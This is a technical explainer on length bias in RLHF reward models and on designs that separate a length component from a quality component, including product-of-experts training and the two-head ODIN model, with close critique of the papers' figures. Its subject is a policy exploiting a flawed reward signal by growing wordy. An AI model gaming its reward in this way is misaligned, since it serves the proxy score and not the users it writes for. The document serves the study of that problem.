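# Reward models with separate length and quality components

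## How a reward model comes to pay for length

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. People cannot judge every response the model writes during training, so developers first train a second language model, called the reward model, to imitate those judgements. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number as a score. The model that developers want to improve, called the policy, then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

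Reward models trained in this way tend to score longer responses higher, even when they are no better. Researchers call this length bias, and policies optimised against a length-biased reward model become wordy. The problem has persisted through several years of work on it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that length influenced scores in all five reward models they tested, though several newer ones penalised verbosity instead of rewarding it. One family of remedies gives the reward model a separate length component so that another component can score quality. Developers then usually train the policy on the quality component alone.

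### From preferences to a policy

A pretrained language model only continues text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses, until it answers questions instead of extending them. The result is called the SFT model. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose recipe became standard, used roughly 10,000 such examples, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

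Reward modelling comes next, and it needs preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Developers typically take a copy of the SFT model and add a small linear layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one) into a score. They train it by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, which takes its name from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons:

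$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over $\mathcal{D}$. The score is $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ is the set of trainable parameters. The sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference in scores into the probability that the chosen response is preferred. If both responses get the same score, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13.

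The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) set out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, comparisons therefore determine a reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt alone, so adding ten points to every answer to one question does not change the loss. A bonus for length does affect the loss, because two answers to the same question usually differ in length. Suppose the score contains a term $a\,L(y)$, where $L(y)$ is the number of tokens in the response and $a$ is a constant. The score difference then contains $a\,(L(y_w) - L(y_l))$, and a positive $a$ lowers the loss on every pair where the chosen response is longer, whether or not it was chosen for its length.

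Policy optimisation is the last stage. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, and receives scores for them from the reward model. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{RL}},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the set of prompts, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to response $y$, and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the same for the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has drifted from the SFT model's (the formula averages it over the prompts too). A larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to its starting point. The penalty is there because the reward model is only reliable on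 text that resembles what it saw in training. Most of the early work maximises this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

The objective has a known exact solution, and it makes the effect of a length bonus easy to see:

$$\pi^{\star}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

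The best policy is the SFT model with each response's probability multiplied by an exponential of the score. A term $a\,L(y)$ in the score therefore multiplies that probability by $\exp(a\,L(y)/\beta)$. With $a = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a response 100 tokens longer than another of equal quality and equal starting probability ends up about seven times as likely. Real training runs may stop well short of this optimum, but they move the policy toward it.

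As of 2026, RLHF is only one part of what developers do to a model after pretraining. Where a program can check an answer, as in mathematics, they often train on the result of that check. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and length bias is one of its known difficulties.

### Longer answers win more often

The length bias starts in the preference data. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measures how often always picking the longer response matches the preference label on three datasets. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) and *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) report, for two more datasets, the share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer.

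| Preference data | Where the labels come from | Longer response chosen | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long-form question answering) | human annotators | 55.7% | Singhal and colleagues |
| HH, a subset (Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues) | human annotators | 58% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Stack (technical questions from StackExchange) | upvotes | 59.6% | Singhal and colleagues |
| RLCD (dialogue) | synthetic: prompts that call for a better or a worse answer | 63.1% | Singhal and colleagues |
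| OpenAssistant, test set (dialogue) | human annotators | 66% | Chen and colleagues |

A model that only counted tokens would do better than chance on all five. The size of the skew varies a good deal, though. It is small in the human preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, where chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

Some of the skew toward longer answers is probably deserved, since a longer answer has room for more information, and Singhal and colleagues allow that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise for. Some of it comes from raters who favour length itself. The preference label does not separate these causes. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats length as a confounder, because it is correlated with the features that make a response good and annotators' biases also tie it to the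 label. A reward model can then use length as a shortcut and still do well on held-out pairs, since those pairs have the same skew. This becomes a problem when the policy starts to write long responses unlike anything in the preference data.

For this reason, a reward model's overall accuracy (the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher) can overstate how well it judges quality. Zhao and colleagues point out that ranking purely by length, with no understanding of the text, would give 100% accuracy on pairs where the chosen response is longer. It would give 0% on pairs where the rejected response is longer. Reporting chosen-longer and rejected-longer accuracy separately reveals this reliance on length, and a wide gap between the two is a warning sign.

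The other common diagnostic is a correlation coefficient between score and length, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's coefficient divides the covariance of the two quantities by the product of their standard deviations and measures how closely the points lie along a straight line. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's computed on ranks, so it equals 1 for any curve that always rises, even if it bends. Kendall's coefficient is the share of response pairs that score and length put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. All three can be zero for a score that rises with length up to a point and then falls, so they can miss the curved effect of length described later.

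### What the early experiments found

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models and policies on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, starting from 7-billion-parameter Llama models. For each prompt, they computed the Pearson correlation between length and score across eight generated responses. The average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD, far stronger than one would guess from the 56% to 63% accuracy of length heuristics. After PPO, the mean response grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

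Sorting responses into buckets 20 tokens wide and comparing the SFT model with the trained policy inside each bucket helps separate the reward gain due to length from the rest. Gains within a bucket cannot come from moving to longer buckets. They made up 2% of the total improvement in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD, and 53% on Stack. Stack is partly a special case because its SFT responses were already near the length limit and had little room to grow.

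Then they threw the reward model away. In its place they put a formula, $1 - |L(y)/L_{\mathrm{target}} - 1|$, which peaks when a response hits a target length (156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack, 120 for RLCD) and takes no account of what the response says. Simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared the resulting policies with the SFT model:

| Win rate against the SFT model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
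|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight SFT responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated annotators may themselves favour long answers, but the bottom row suggests that this doesn't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT responses averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the formula-trained policy won 56% of the time with 118 tokens. Training on length therefore changed more than the length of the responses. Singhal and colleagues guess that the KL penalty rules out padding and repetition, which are improbable under the SFT model, and leaves more descriptive writing as the easy way to get longer. When they switched the penalty off, the win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell to 53% and 51%. Whether or not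 that guess is right, the learned reward models hardly improved on a formula that ignores content, at least by this judge's ratings.

During policy optimisation, strengthening the KL penalty, penalising length, rescaling rewards and excluding long outputs often shortened responses relative to ordinary PPO. However, every policy that trained successfully still wrote longer responses than the SFT model, and training with the length penalty failed on WebGPT and Stack. These results suggested that the problem came from the reward model.

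The natural fix is to balance the data by discarding pairs until chosen responses are longer as often as they are shorter, and by the same amounts. On WebGPT, this reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. It worked better on Stack, where the correlation fell to −0.09 and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%. The resulting policy wrote shorter responses than the SFT model and beat standard PPO 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, from 0.67 to 0.62. Another fix added artificial pairs in which a response to the right prompt is preferred over a response to a different prompt. This preserved accuracy on all three datasets but left correlations between 0.35 and 0.43.

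A mild skew in the labels can produce a strong dependence on length, one that can survive balancing, because length is easy to learn and most of what distinguishes a good answer is hard. Singhal and colleagues tracked the score difference on each training pair across epochs (passes through the data). For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the model never learned to tell the two responses apart. In the overwhelming majority of pairs it separated confidently, the longer response had the higher score, and this was also true of the pairs it confidently got wrong. A small set of easy pairs can therefore dominate what the model learns.

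### Giving length a component of its own

If the reward model is going to learn length anyway, one can give it somewhere to put it. Chen and colleagues write the score as a sum of a quality component and a length component:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = r^{Q}_\theta(x,y) + r^{L}_\theta(x,y)$$

During reward modelling, the sum goes into the Bradley–Terry loss as before. When a response wins because it is long, $r^{L}$ can account for the win, so $r^{Q}$ doesn't have to. The developers discard $r^{L}$ before policy optimisation, so the policy receives only $r^{Q}$.

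The loss depends only on the sum of the two components, so moving any quantity from one to the other leaves it unchanged. The length effect could sit entirely in $r^{Q}$, or real quality could end up in $r^{L}$ and be discarded with it. A further constraint is needed to put the length effect in $r^{L}$, and the designs are easiest to tell apart by what inputs the length component receives.

In ODIN, designed by Chen and colleagues, the length and quality components are linear outputs of one network that reads the full text. Nothing in this architecture stops the length output from picking up quality, so the loss needs extra terms that make the length output track the token count and keep the quality output from tracking it.

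Shen and colleagues use a separate, much smaller model to capture length. They feed it a copy of the text with random Gaussian noise added to the vectors that represent the tokens, which damages the meaning but doesn't change the number of tokens. They hope that a weak model given this input will learn little besides length, although the noise may not remove all of the meaning.

The length component can also receive only the token count. Zhao and colleagues train a small network to predict, from length alone, the scores of a reward model that is already length-biased, and then retrain the reward model so that its scores no longer correlate with the prediction. The fitted curve serves as $r^{L}$, although they do not write the reward as a sum. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) uses a simpler method, adding a penalty to the reward model's loss computed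 from the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses. A component that receives only length cannot capture the wording or accuracy of an answer. It also cannot take the prompt into account, so it treats 300 tokens the same way whether the user asked for an essay or for the capital of France.

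## A small biased model that absorbs length: the product of experts

Shen and colleagues score each response with two language models. The 7-billion-parameter main expert is meant to learn quality, and the 560-million-parameter bias-only expert is meant to pick up the length shortcut. They train both models together on the same preference pairs and discard the small one before policy optimisation.

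The small model is eventually discarded, but it changes what the large model learns because of how the design combines their scores.

### Multiplying the experts' probabilities

Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, proposed combining several simple probability models, which he called experts, by multiplying the probabilities they give to each possible outcome and then rescaling so that the results sum to one:

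$$p(d) = \frac{\prod_m f_m(d)}{\sum_c \prod_m f_m(c)}$$

Here $f_m(d)$ is the probability that expert $m$ gives to outcome $d$, and $c$ runs over all possible outcomes. A mixture, the more familiar way to combine models, averages their probabilities. A product can be much sharper than any of its experts, because an outcome needs a decent probability from all of them. In a model of sentences, one expert could enforce tense agreement and another the order of adjectives, without either modeling anything else about English.

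The sum in the denominator is very expensive when the outcomes are all possible images or sentences, and most of Hinton's paper is about how to avoid computing it. A preference pair has only two outcomes, so the problem disappears. Write $a$ for the main expert's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, and $b$ for the same difference from the bias-only expert. On its own, the main expert gives the chosen response a probability $\sigma(a)$ of winning and the rejected one $\sigma(-a)$. The product of the two experts gives

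$$P(\text{chosen wins}) = \frac{\sigma(a)\,\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)\,\sigma(b) + \sigma(-a)\,\sigma(-b)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}e^{-b}} = \sigma(a+b)$$

The middle step divides the numerator and denominator by $\sigma(a)\,\sigma(b)$ and uses $\sigma(-z)/\sigma(z) = e^{-z}$. So multiplying the experts' probabilities amounts to adding their score differences. This is the same sum of a quality component and a length component, trained with the same Bradley–Terry loss, as in the previous section.

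The loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(a+b)$, and its derivative with respect to $a$ is $-(1-\sigma(a+b))$. Each training step therefore pushes $a$ upward in proportion to $1-\sigma(a+b)$, which is the probability that the two experts together give to the wrong response. Suppose the main expert already leans slightly towards the chosen response, with $a = 0.5$:

| Bias-only expert | $b$ | Combined probability that the chosen response wins | Push on $a$ |
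|---|---|---|---|
| absent, or indifferent | 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| strongly favours the chosen response | 2 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| strongly favours the rejected response | −2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

If the bias-only expert has learned that longer responses win, $b = 2$ means the chosen response is much longer. Length already explains the label, so the main expert learns almost nothing from the pair. With $b = -2$ the shorter response won, and the main expert gets about twice the usual push towards whatever made it better. The effect is close to giving more weight to pairs where the shorter response won, but unlike balancing, it discards no pairs. A mixture would have a much weaker effect. With equal weights on the two experts, the pushes in the three rows would be 0.21, 0.16 and 0.32.

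### Earlier uses against shortcuts in datasets

In 2019 three groups applied this arithmetic to natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the standard datasets often produced contradictions by negating the first sentence, so the word "not" predicts that label. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) showed that such cues let a classifier get 61.8% right on one of these datasets without seeing the first sentence, compared with 34.2% for always guessing the most common label.

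To fix this, they first train a biased classifier on a deliberately insufficient input, such as the second sentence alone, and freeze it. They then train a second classifier on the full input, adding the frozen classifier's scores to its own during training, and use only the second at test time. The second classifier gets no gradient from examples where the biased one is already certain and right, and it trains as usual on examples where the biased one gives every label equal probability.

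Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, arrived at the same two-step procedure and set out the assumption behind it. Let $c$ be the label, $x^b$ the biased features of an example, and $x^{-b}$ everything else about it. If $x^b$ and $x^{-b}$ are independent once the label is known, then

$$p(c\mid x) \;\propto\; p(c\mid x^{-b})\,\frac{p(c\mid x^b)}{p(c)}$$

The bias-only model supplies $p(c\mid x^b)$, so the main model only has to supply the unbiased part. For preference pairs presented in random order, $p(c)$ is one half for either response and drops out. The independence assumption is harder to justify. It requires that, given which response won, the difference in length gives no information about the rest of the text, but a longer answer usually has more facts, examples and caveats whether it won or lost.

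Clark and colleagues also tested what happens when the assumption fails. They added an artificial token to each inference example. In 80% of the examples the token matched the label 90% of the time, and in the other 20% it was random. A second token marked which kind of example it was. The bias-only model saw only the first token. The main model saw both, and learned to recognise the examples where the bias-only model would be unreliable and to subtract its prediction in advance. Used alone on those examples, the main model was biased against the class the first token indicated, giving it an average probability of 22.5%, whereas a model that ignored the token would have given it about 33%.

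The same could happen with length. On a prompt that calls for a short factual answer, the main expert can learn a length penalty that cancels its partner's misleading length bonus. The penalty stays in the main expert when the developers discard the partner. Clark and colleagues avoided this by letting the model learn how much weight to give the bias-only prediction for each example, which raised the figure to 34.5%. Shen and colleagues' reward model has no such weight.

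Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, avoided the inconvenience of two-step training by training both models at once. They kept two safeguards: the bias-only model sees only the biased part of the input, and it has its own loss, so it must predict the label without the main model's help. On a fact-checking dataset, they gave it the claims without the evidence. The main model's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 66.3% on a test set where the claims alone don't reveal the label, and from 86.0% to 86.5% on ordinary held-out data.

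### Getting a small model to learn length without telling it to

Shen and colleagues follow the joint training of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues but drop both safeguards. Their bias-only expert reads the whole text, and the two experts share one loss. They consider it an advantage that developers need not specify the shortcut beforehand. They rely on making the small model too crude to learn much besides the shortcut.

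Three choices help the bias-only expert absorb length. First, it is a 560-million-parameter BLOOMZ model, less than a tenth the size of the main expert, and it starts from a general pretrained model, while the main expert starts from the SFT model. Second, it trains at a higher learning rate, because earlier work found that small models with large learning rates pick up simpler, coarser patterns. Third, the Gaussian noise described earlier is added to its input.

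The paper is inconsistent about the learning rates. Its description of the method says that the bias-only expert's rate is typically three times the main expert's, but the settings listed for the experiments are $8\times10^{-6}$ and $5\times10^{-6}$, a ratio of 1.6. The difference matters because the combined loss depends only on $a+b$, so its derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ are identical. Training therefore pushes both experts equally hard to reward length, and the share of the length effect each one absorbs depends on how fast it learns that effect.

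In a toy version, each expert is a coefficient multiplied by the length difference, and both coefficients start at zero. Under plain gradient descent they grow in proportion to their learning rates. If the biased expert's learning rate is 3 times the main expert's, the main expert ends up with 25% of the length effect, and if it is 1.6 times, 38%. Real networks differ in size and use more elaborate optimisers, so these percentages aren't predictions, but they do show that joint training with a shared loss tends to divide the length effect between the experts. The two-step procedure does better because the frozen model has already been fitted to length, so the average gradient on the main expert's length coefficient is zero when its training starts.

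The paper's formula for the combined score raises a further difficulty. It reads

$$\hat r(x,y) = \mathrm{Softmax}\big(\log r_\phi(x,y) + \log r_\psi(x,y)\big)$$

where $r_\phi$ is the main expert and $r_\psi$ the bias-only expert. It has the same form as Clark and colleagues' formula, but theirs takes the logarithm of class probabilities, and here $r_\phi$ and $r_\psi$ are raw scores. Raw scores can be negative, in which case the logarithm doesn't exist. (The ordinary BLOOMZ reward model gives its own SFT policy an average of −1.008 on one test.) A softmax over a single number is always 1. If the softmax runs over the two responses instead, the combined scores lie between 0 and 1, and since the paper then puts their difference through the Bradley–Terry loss, that loss can never fall below 0.31, however good the experts are. The most sensible reading is that the scores first become pair probabilities,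 which gives the sum $a+b$ derived above. That is the product of experts Shen and colleagues say they are using, though the formula alone does not settle what their code computes.

### Shorter responses, with some length effect left

The experiments use 7-billion-parameter models from 2022 and 2023: BLOOMZ, LLaMA and Alpaca, the last of these a LLaMA model already tuned to follow instructions. The preference data is Anthropic's HH set, along with a fixed split of it called rm-static. The correlation between score and length on the HH evaluation data fell in every case:

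| Base model | Spearman, ordinary reward model | Spearman, main expert | Pearson, ordinary reward model | Pearson, main expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.387 | 0.235 | 0.393 | 0.299 |
| LLaMA | 0.263 | 0.242 | 0.277 | 0.221 |
| Alpaca | 0.179 | 0.135 | 0.177 | 0.149 |

The largest drop was in the Spearman correlation for BLOOMZ, which fell by 39%. For LLaMA it fell by 8%. In all six comparisons, more than 60% of the original correlation remained. Some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate, and Shen and colleagues say their method alleviates length bias but does not necessarily eliminate it.

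The policies became less wordy. Shen and colleagues trained one with PPO on the ordinary reward model and another on the main expert alone, and measured the average length of their responses to held-out prompts:

| Prompts | Base model | SFT model | PPO, ordinary reward model | PPO, main expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | BLOOMZ | 502 | 513 | 507 |
| HH | LLaMA | 468 | 503 | 485 |
| HH | Alpaca | 513 | 689 | 586 |
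| rm-static | BLOOMZ | 494 | 517 | 501 |
| rm-static | LLaMA | 473 | 513 | 489 |
| rm-static | Alpaca | 532 | 721 | 617 |

The lengths are probably in characters. The paper doesn't give the unit, but averages of 689 and 721 would exceed the 512-token limit that Shen and colleagues set for PPO if they were in tokens, and in one of their examples the number 1024 appears beside a response of roughly a thousand characters. In every row, policies trained on the main expert still write longer responses than the SFT model, but the method removes between half and 70% of the growth that ordinary PPO causes. The training curves also show that responses kept lengthening throughout training under the ordinary reward model, but lengthened a little and then levelled off under the main expert.

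It's less clear that the responses got better. Human annotators preferred the policy trained on the main expert to the ordinary PPO policy 57.5% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The figure was 59.6% with GPT-4 as the judge and 61.4% with AlpacaFarm, a framework that simulates annotators with language models. Against the SFT model, the human figure was only 54.2%. The two human results hint that ordinary PPO made the Alpaca model slightly worse than it was before RLHF, and that much of the new method's benefit came from avoiding this. But Shen and colleagues say only that the human evaluation used a limited number of samples, so we can't tell whether 54.2% differs from chance. The policy also beat the responses marked as chosen in the HH data 67.7% of the time, which probably reflects the quality of those responses more than the method.

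Shen and colleagues also scored the policies with five reward models, and claim that their method achieves higher rewards with shorter outputs. But in their results table, the policy trained on the main expert scores higher than ordinary PPO in eleven of thirty comparisons, which cover three base models and two prompt sets. For LLaMA, it scores lower with all five reward models on both prompt sets. One of the five, built on GPT-J, an older model outside the BLOOMZ and LLaMA families, scores it lower in all six of its comparisons, though sometimes by very little. Reward models that still favour length should give shorter responses lower scores, so these results don't show that the policies got worse, but they do undercut the claim of higher rewards.

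### Did the small model learn only length?

The design depends on the bias-only expert learning length and little else, because anything it learns about quality is lost when the developers discard it.

The accuracy figures are worrying because the bias-only expert, which reads noisy text and has less than a tenth of the parameters, comes within one point of the larger models. On HH, it picks the chosen response 66.58% of the time, compared with 66.94% for the ordinary BLOOMZ reward model, 67.11% for the main expert with the product of experts, and 67.53% for the main expert with input noise as well. (The paper labels the two main-expert rows as being without the product and without the noise, but one of them still lists a bias-only expert and the text credits the two techniques with the gains, so "without" looks like a slip for "with".)

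Length alone can't account for the bias-only expert's accuracy. Always picking the longer response would score about 58%, by Zhao and colleagues' count on test pairs from the rm-static split, and the expert scores more than eight points higher. Part of the gap could come from the prompt, if the expert learned that longer answers win for some requests and shorter ones for others. But it would then have to understand some of the text, which the noise was meant to prevent. In 2019, He and colleagues warned that a classifier with an insufficient input may still pick up useful information, so its success is not entirely due to bias.

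Shen and colleagues describe the bias-only expert as relying primarily on length, because its scores differ less between chosen and rejected responses than the main expert's do. This is weak evidence, since accuracy depends only on the sign of the difference, and a model with smaller differences can rank pairs almost as well. If each expert had learned half of the same score, their accuracies would be identical. Their nearly equal accuracies are therefore what we would expect if training had not separated length from quality at all. The lower correlations with length suggest that there was some separation.

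A further experiment on the size of the models makes matters more confusing. Its table of accuracies has one row for each of four BLOOMZ sizes:

| Size | Bias-only expert | Main expert |
|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 56.4% | 57.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| 3 billion | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| 7.1 billion | 66.7% | 67.5% |

If the table's sizes refer to the bias-only expert, the 560-million model scores 56.4% in this table and 66.6% in the main experiment. The lower score is roughly what a length rule would get, which would support the claim of separation, but then it is hard to see why the main expert falls to 57.1%. If the sizes refer to the main expert, the bias-only expert's accuracy rises by ten points as the main expert grows, which could not happen if it were a pure length rule. Perhaps both experts change size together, in which case the table doesn't test the pairing that Shen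 and colleagues used. In every row the two experts score within a point of each other.

As a baseline, Shen and colleagues trained an Alpaca policy on the bias-only expert's scores alone. Its responses averaged 684 on HH and 713 on rm-static, almost as long as those from ordinary PPO, so the bias-only expert rewards length, or things that come with it. On the rm-static prompts, four of the five reward models, including two main experts from the new method, gave this policy the highest score of any Alpaca policy. The LLaMA main expert gave it 3.845, against 3.428 for the policy trained on the main expert. If the main expert had stopped rewarding what the bias-only expert rewards, it should not give a higher score to a policy trained only on the bias-only expert. On the HH prompts, the LLaMA main expert again ranked this policy first, but the BLOOMZ main expert ranked it last. The GPT-J model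 scored it below even the SFT model on both sets of prompts.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues could show that their method worked because they had a test set in which the shortcut was useless. Shen and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out pairs that share the training data's skew towards longer answers, where a gain of 0.6 points might reflect better judgement or chance. (With 5,000 test pairs, the number in rm-static, the standard error on a single accuracy of 67% is about 0.7 points, although comparing two models on the same pairs is somewhat more precise.) Separate accuracies for pairs where the chosen answer is longer and pairs where the rejected answer is longer would have shown more directly whether the main expert had stopped relying on length, but their paper reports only the overall figure.

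They looked at one other kind of task, summarising Reddit posts, but only to measure the problem. PPO summaries averaged 220 in length without the KL penalty and 51 with it, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones 58% to 42%.

### A retest on newer models

Later papers on length bias cite the method more often than they test it. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) classifies it as a mixture of experts, although the method depends on combining the experts as a product. Zhao and colleagues describe it but compare their own method with a length penalty and ODIN instead.

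Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, did run it, as a baseline for a method of their own. They used PPO to train two Llama 3 policies with 8 billion parameters each against several reward models, and measured average accuracy on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following:

| Reward model used for PPO | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B after SFT only |
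|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Skywork) | 63.31% | 56.94% |
| Ordinary, minus 0.001 per token | 61.36% | 56.54% |
| Product of experts | 63.14% | 57.85% |
| Li and colleagues' own method | 66.20% | 59.25% |

The product of experts averaged slightly below the ordinary reward model on one policy and about a point above it on the other. Differences that small mean little here, since scores on individual benchmarks moved far more. On RACE, a reading comprehension test, the Llama-3.1 policy scored 53.9% with the ordinary reward model and 78.9% with the length penalty. The benchmarks also don't measure verbosity, so a method could eliminate length bias without changing the averages.

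It is also unclear whether Li and colleagues tested Shen and colleagues' original method. They describe it as adding a second output head to the reward model to predict a length score, whereas the original uses two separate networks. If their implementation matches their description, it lacks the bias-only expert's small size and separate input, on which the original relies. Their objection that the method can only handle biases that are a single number, such as length, applies to a head that predicts a length score but not to products of experts in general. The 2019 work used a product of experts against shortcuts as varied as question types and the wording of a single sentence.

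Their training data suggests a limitation of the method itself. In the Skywork preference pairs, chosen responses are shorter than rejected ones on average (623 tokens against 707, counting the prompt in both). Yet an ordinary reward model trained on these pairs still gave longer responses higher scores on a separate benchmark (Pearson correlation 0.53). A bias-only expert can absorb a shortcut only if it helps predict the training labels. If it learned anything about length from these pairs, it would probably learn that shorter responses win, and the main expert would then learn most from pairs in which the longer response won. The product of experts would therefore correct for a preference for short answers in a reward model that prefers long ones.

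## Two heads on one network: architecture and training loss

The bias-only expert of Shen and colleagues must infer length from noisy text without a token count. The two-head reward model of Chen and colleagues uses token counts directly. They named the method ODIN, after the Norse god who gave up an eye for wisdom, because it discards one of its two outputs before policy optimisation.

### One backbone, two scores

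In an ordinary reward model, the linear layer reads one score from the vector $h(x,y)$ that the language model, or backbone, produces for a prompt and response. Chen and colleagues start from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model built on Llama 2, whose vector has 4,096 entries. They widen the linear layer from one output to two:

$$r^{Q}(x,y) = W_Q\,h(x,y), \qquad r^{L}(x,y) = W_L\,h(x,y)$$

$W_Q$ and $W_L$ are rows of 4,096 weights each. $W_L$ is the only addition to the network, which already has about seven billion weights. One pass through the backbone produces both scores.

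The ranking loss, $\mathcal{L}^{R}$, is the Bradley–Terry loss on the sum of the two scores.

Two rows can't express more rewards than one, because the sum of their outputs is $(W_Q + W_L)\,h$, a single linear projection of the same vector. Chen and colleagues suggest that two rows should have better capacity, but that can't be right in this sense.

### The ranking loss does not determine the split

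Adding any vector $v$ to $W_Q$ and subtracting it from $W_L$ leaves their sum unchanged, so every prediction and the loss also stay the same. Training on the ranking loss alone therefore can't determine which row should represent length.

Suppose the backbone produced only two features, the accuracy of an answer and its length in hundreds of tokens, and training settled on total weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for length. A short answer with accuracy 0.9 and 100 tokens gets a total of 1.4. A long one with accuracy 0.4 and 300 tokens gets 1.9. Here are three ways to split the weights, all with these same totals:

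| Split | $W_Q$ | $W_L$ | Quality score, short answer | Quality score, long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | (1, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Even | (0.5, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Swapped | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.50 |

With the swapped split, developers would throw away accuracy and train the policy on length.

Training on the ranking loss alone would end near the even split, because the two rows receive identical gradients, as the two scores do in the product of experts. Each step changes both rows by the same amount, so their difference stays at its random starting value. Once the learned weights are much larger than the starting values, each row holds about half the reward, including half the length bonus. Discarding one row would then halve the reward. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, rescaling the reward is equivalent to rescaling the KL coefficient,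 so halving the reward is the same as doubling $\beta$. The policy would stay closer to the SFT model, but the reward would favour length over accuracy as much as before.

Chen and colleagues justify adding supervision by citing a proof about generative models. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that a model can't learn to separate the underlying factors in its data without supervision unless the model and the data both have suitable built-in assumptions. The problem here is similar. ODIN supervises only the length component, using token counts. The quality component captures whatever else helps to predict the labels, which could include other biases, such as a preference for bullet points or flattery.

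### Supervising the split with token counts

The supervision comes from a length loss, where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation and $L(y)$ the number of tokens in the response:

$$\mathcal{L}^{L} = \big|\rho(r^{Q}, L)\big| - \rho(r^{L}, L)$$

The first term is smallest when the quality score has no correlation with length. Without the absolute value, training would push that correlation down to −1, and the quality score would become a length penalty. The second term has no absolute value, so it is lowest when the length score rises in step with the token count. The length loss ranges from −1 to 2.

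This form assumes that the bias favours long answers, but in the Skywork pairs described earlier, the chosen responses are shorter on average. A length score that must rise with length can't represent a preference for short answers, so the ranking loss and the length loss would pull $r^{L}$ in opposite directions.

A loss of exactly −1 has a useful consequence. It requires $\rho(r^{Q}, L) = 0$ and $\rho(r^{L}, L) = 1$, and a Pearson correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. So $r^{L} = c + kL(y)$ for some constant $c$ and some positive $k$, for every response in the batch. Adding a constant to a quantity or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change its correlations, and therefore

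$$\rho(r^{Q}, r^{L}) = \rho(r^{Q}, c + kL) = \rho(r^{Q}, L) = 0$$

Chen and colleagues interpret this zero as a sign that the two heads did not adapt to each other to lower the ranking loss. The zero also means the length component has become a fixed bonus of $k$ points per token, regardless of what the text says.

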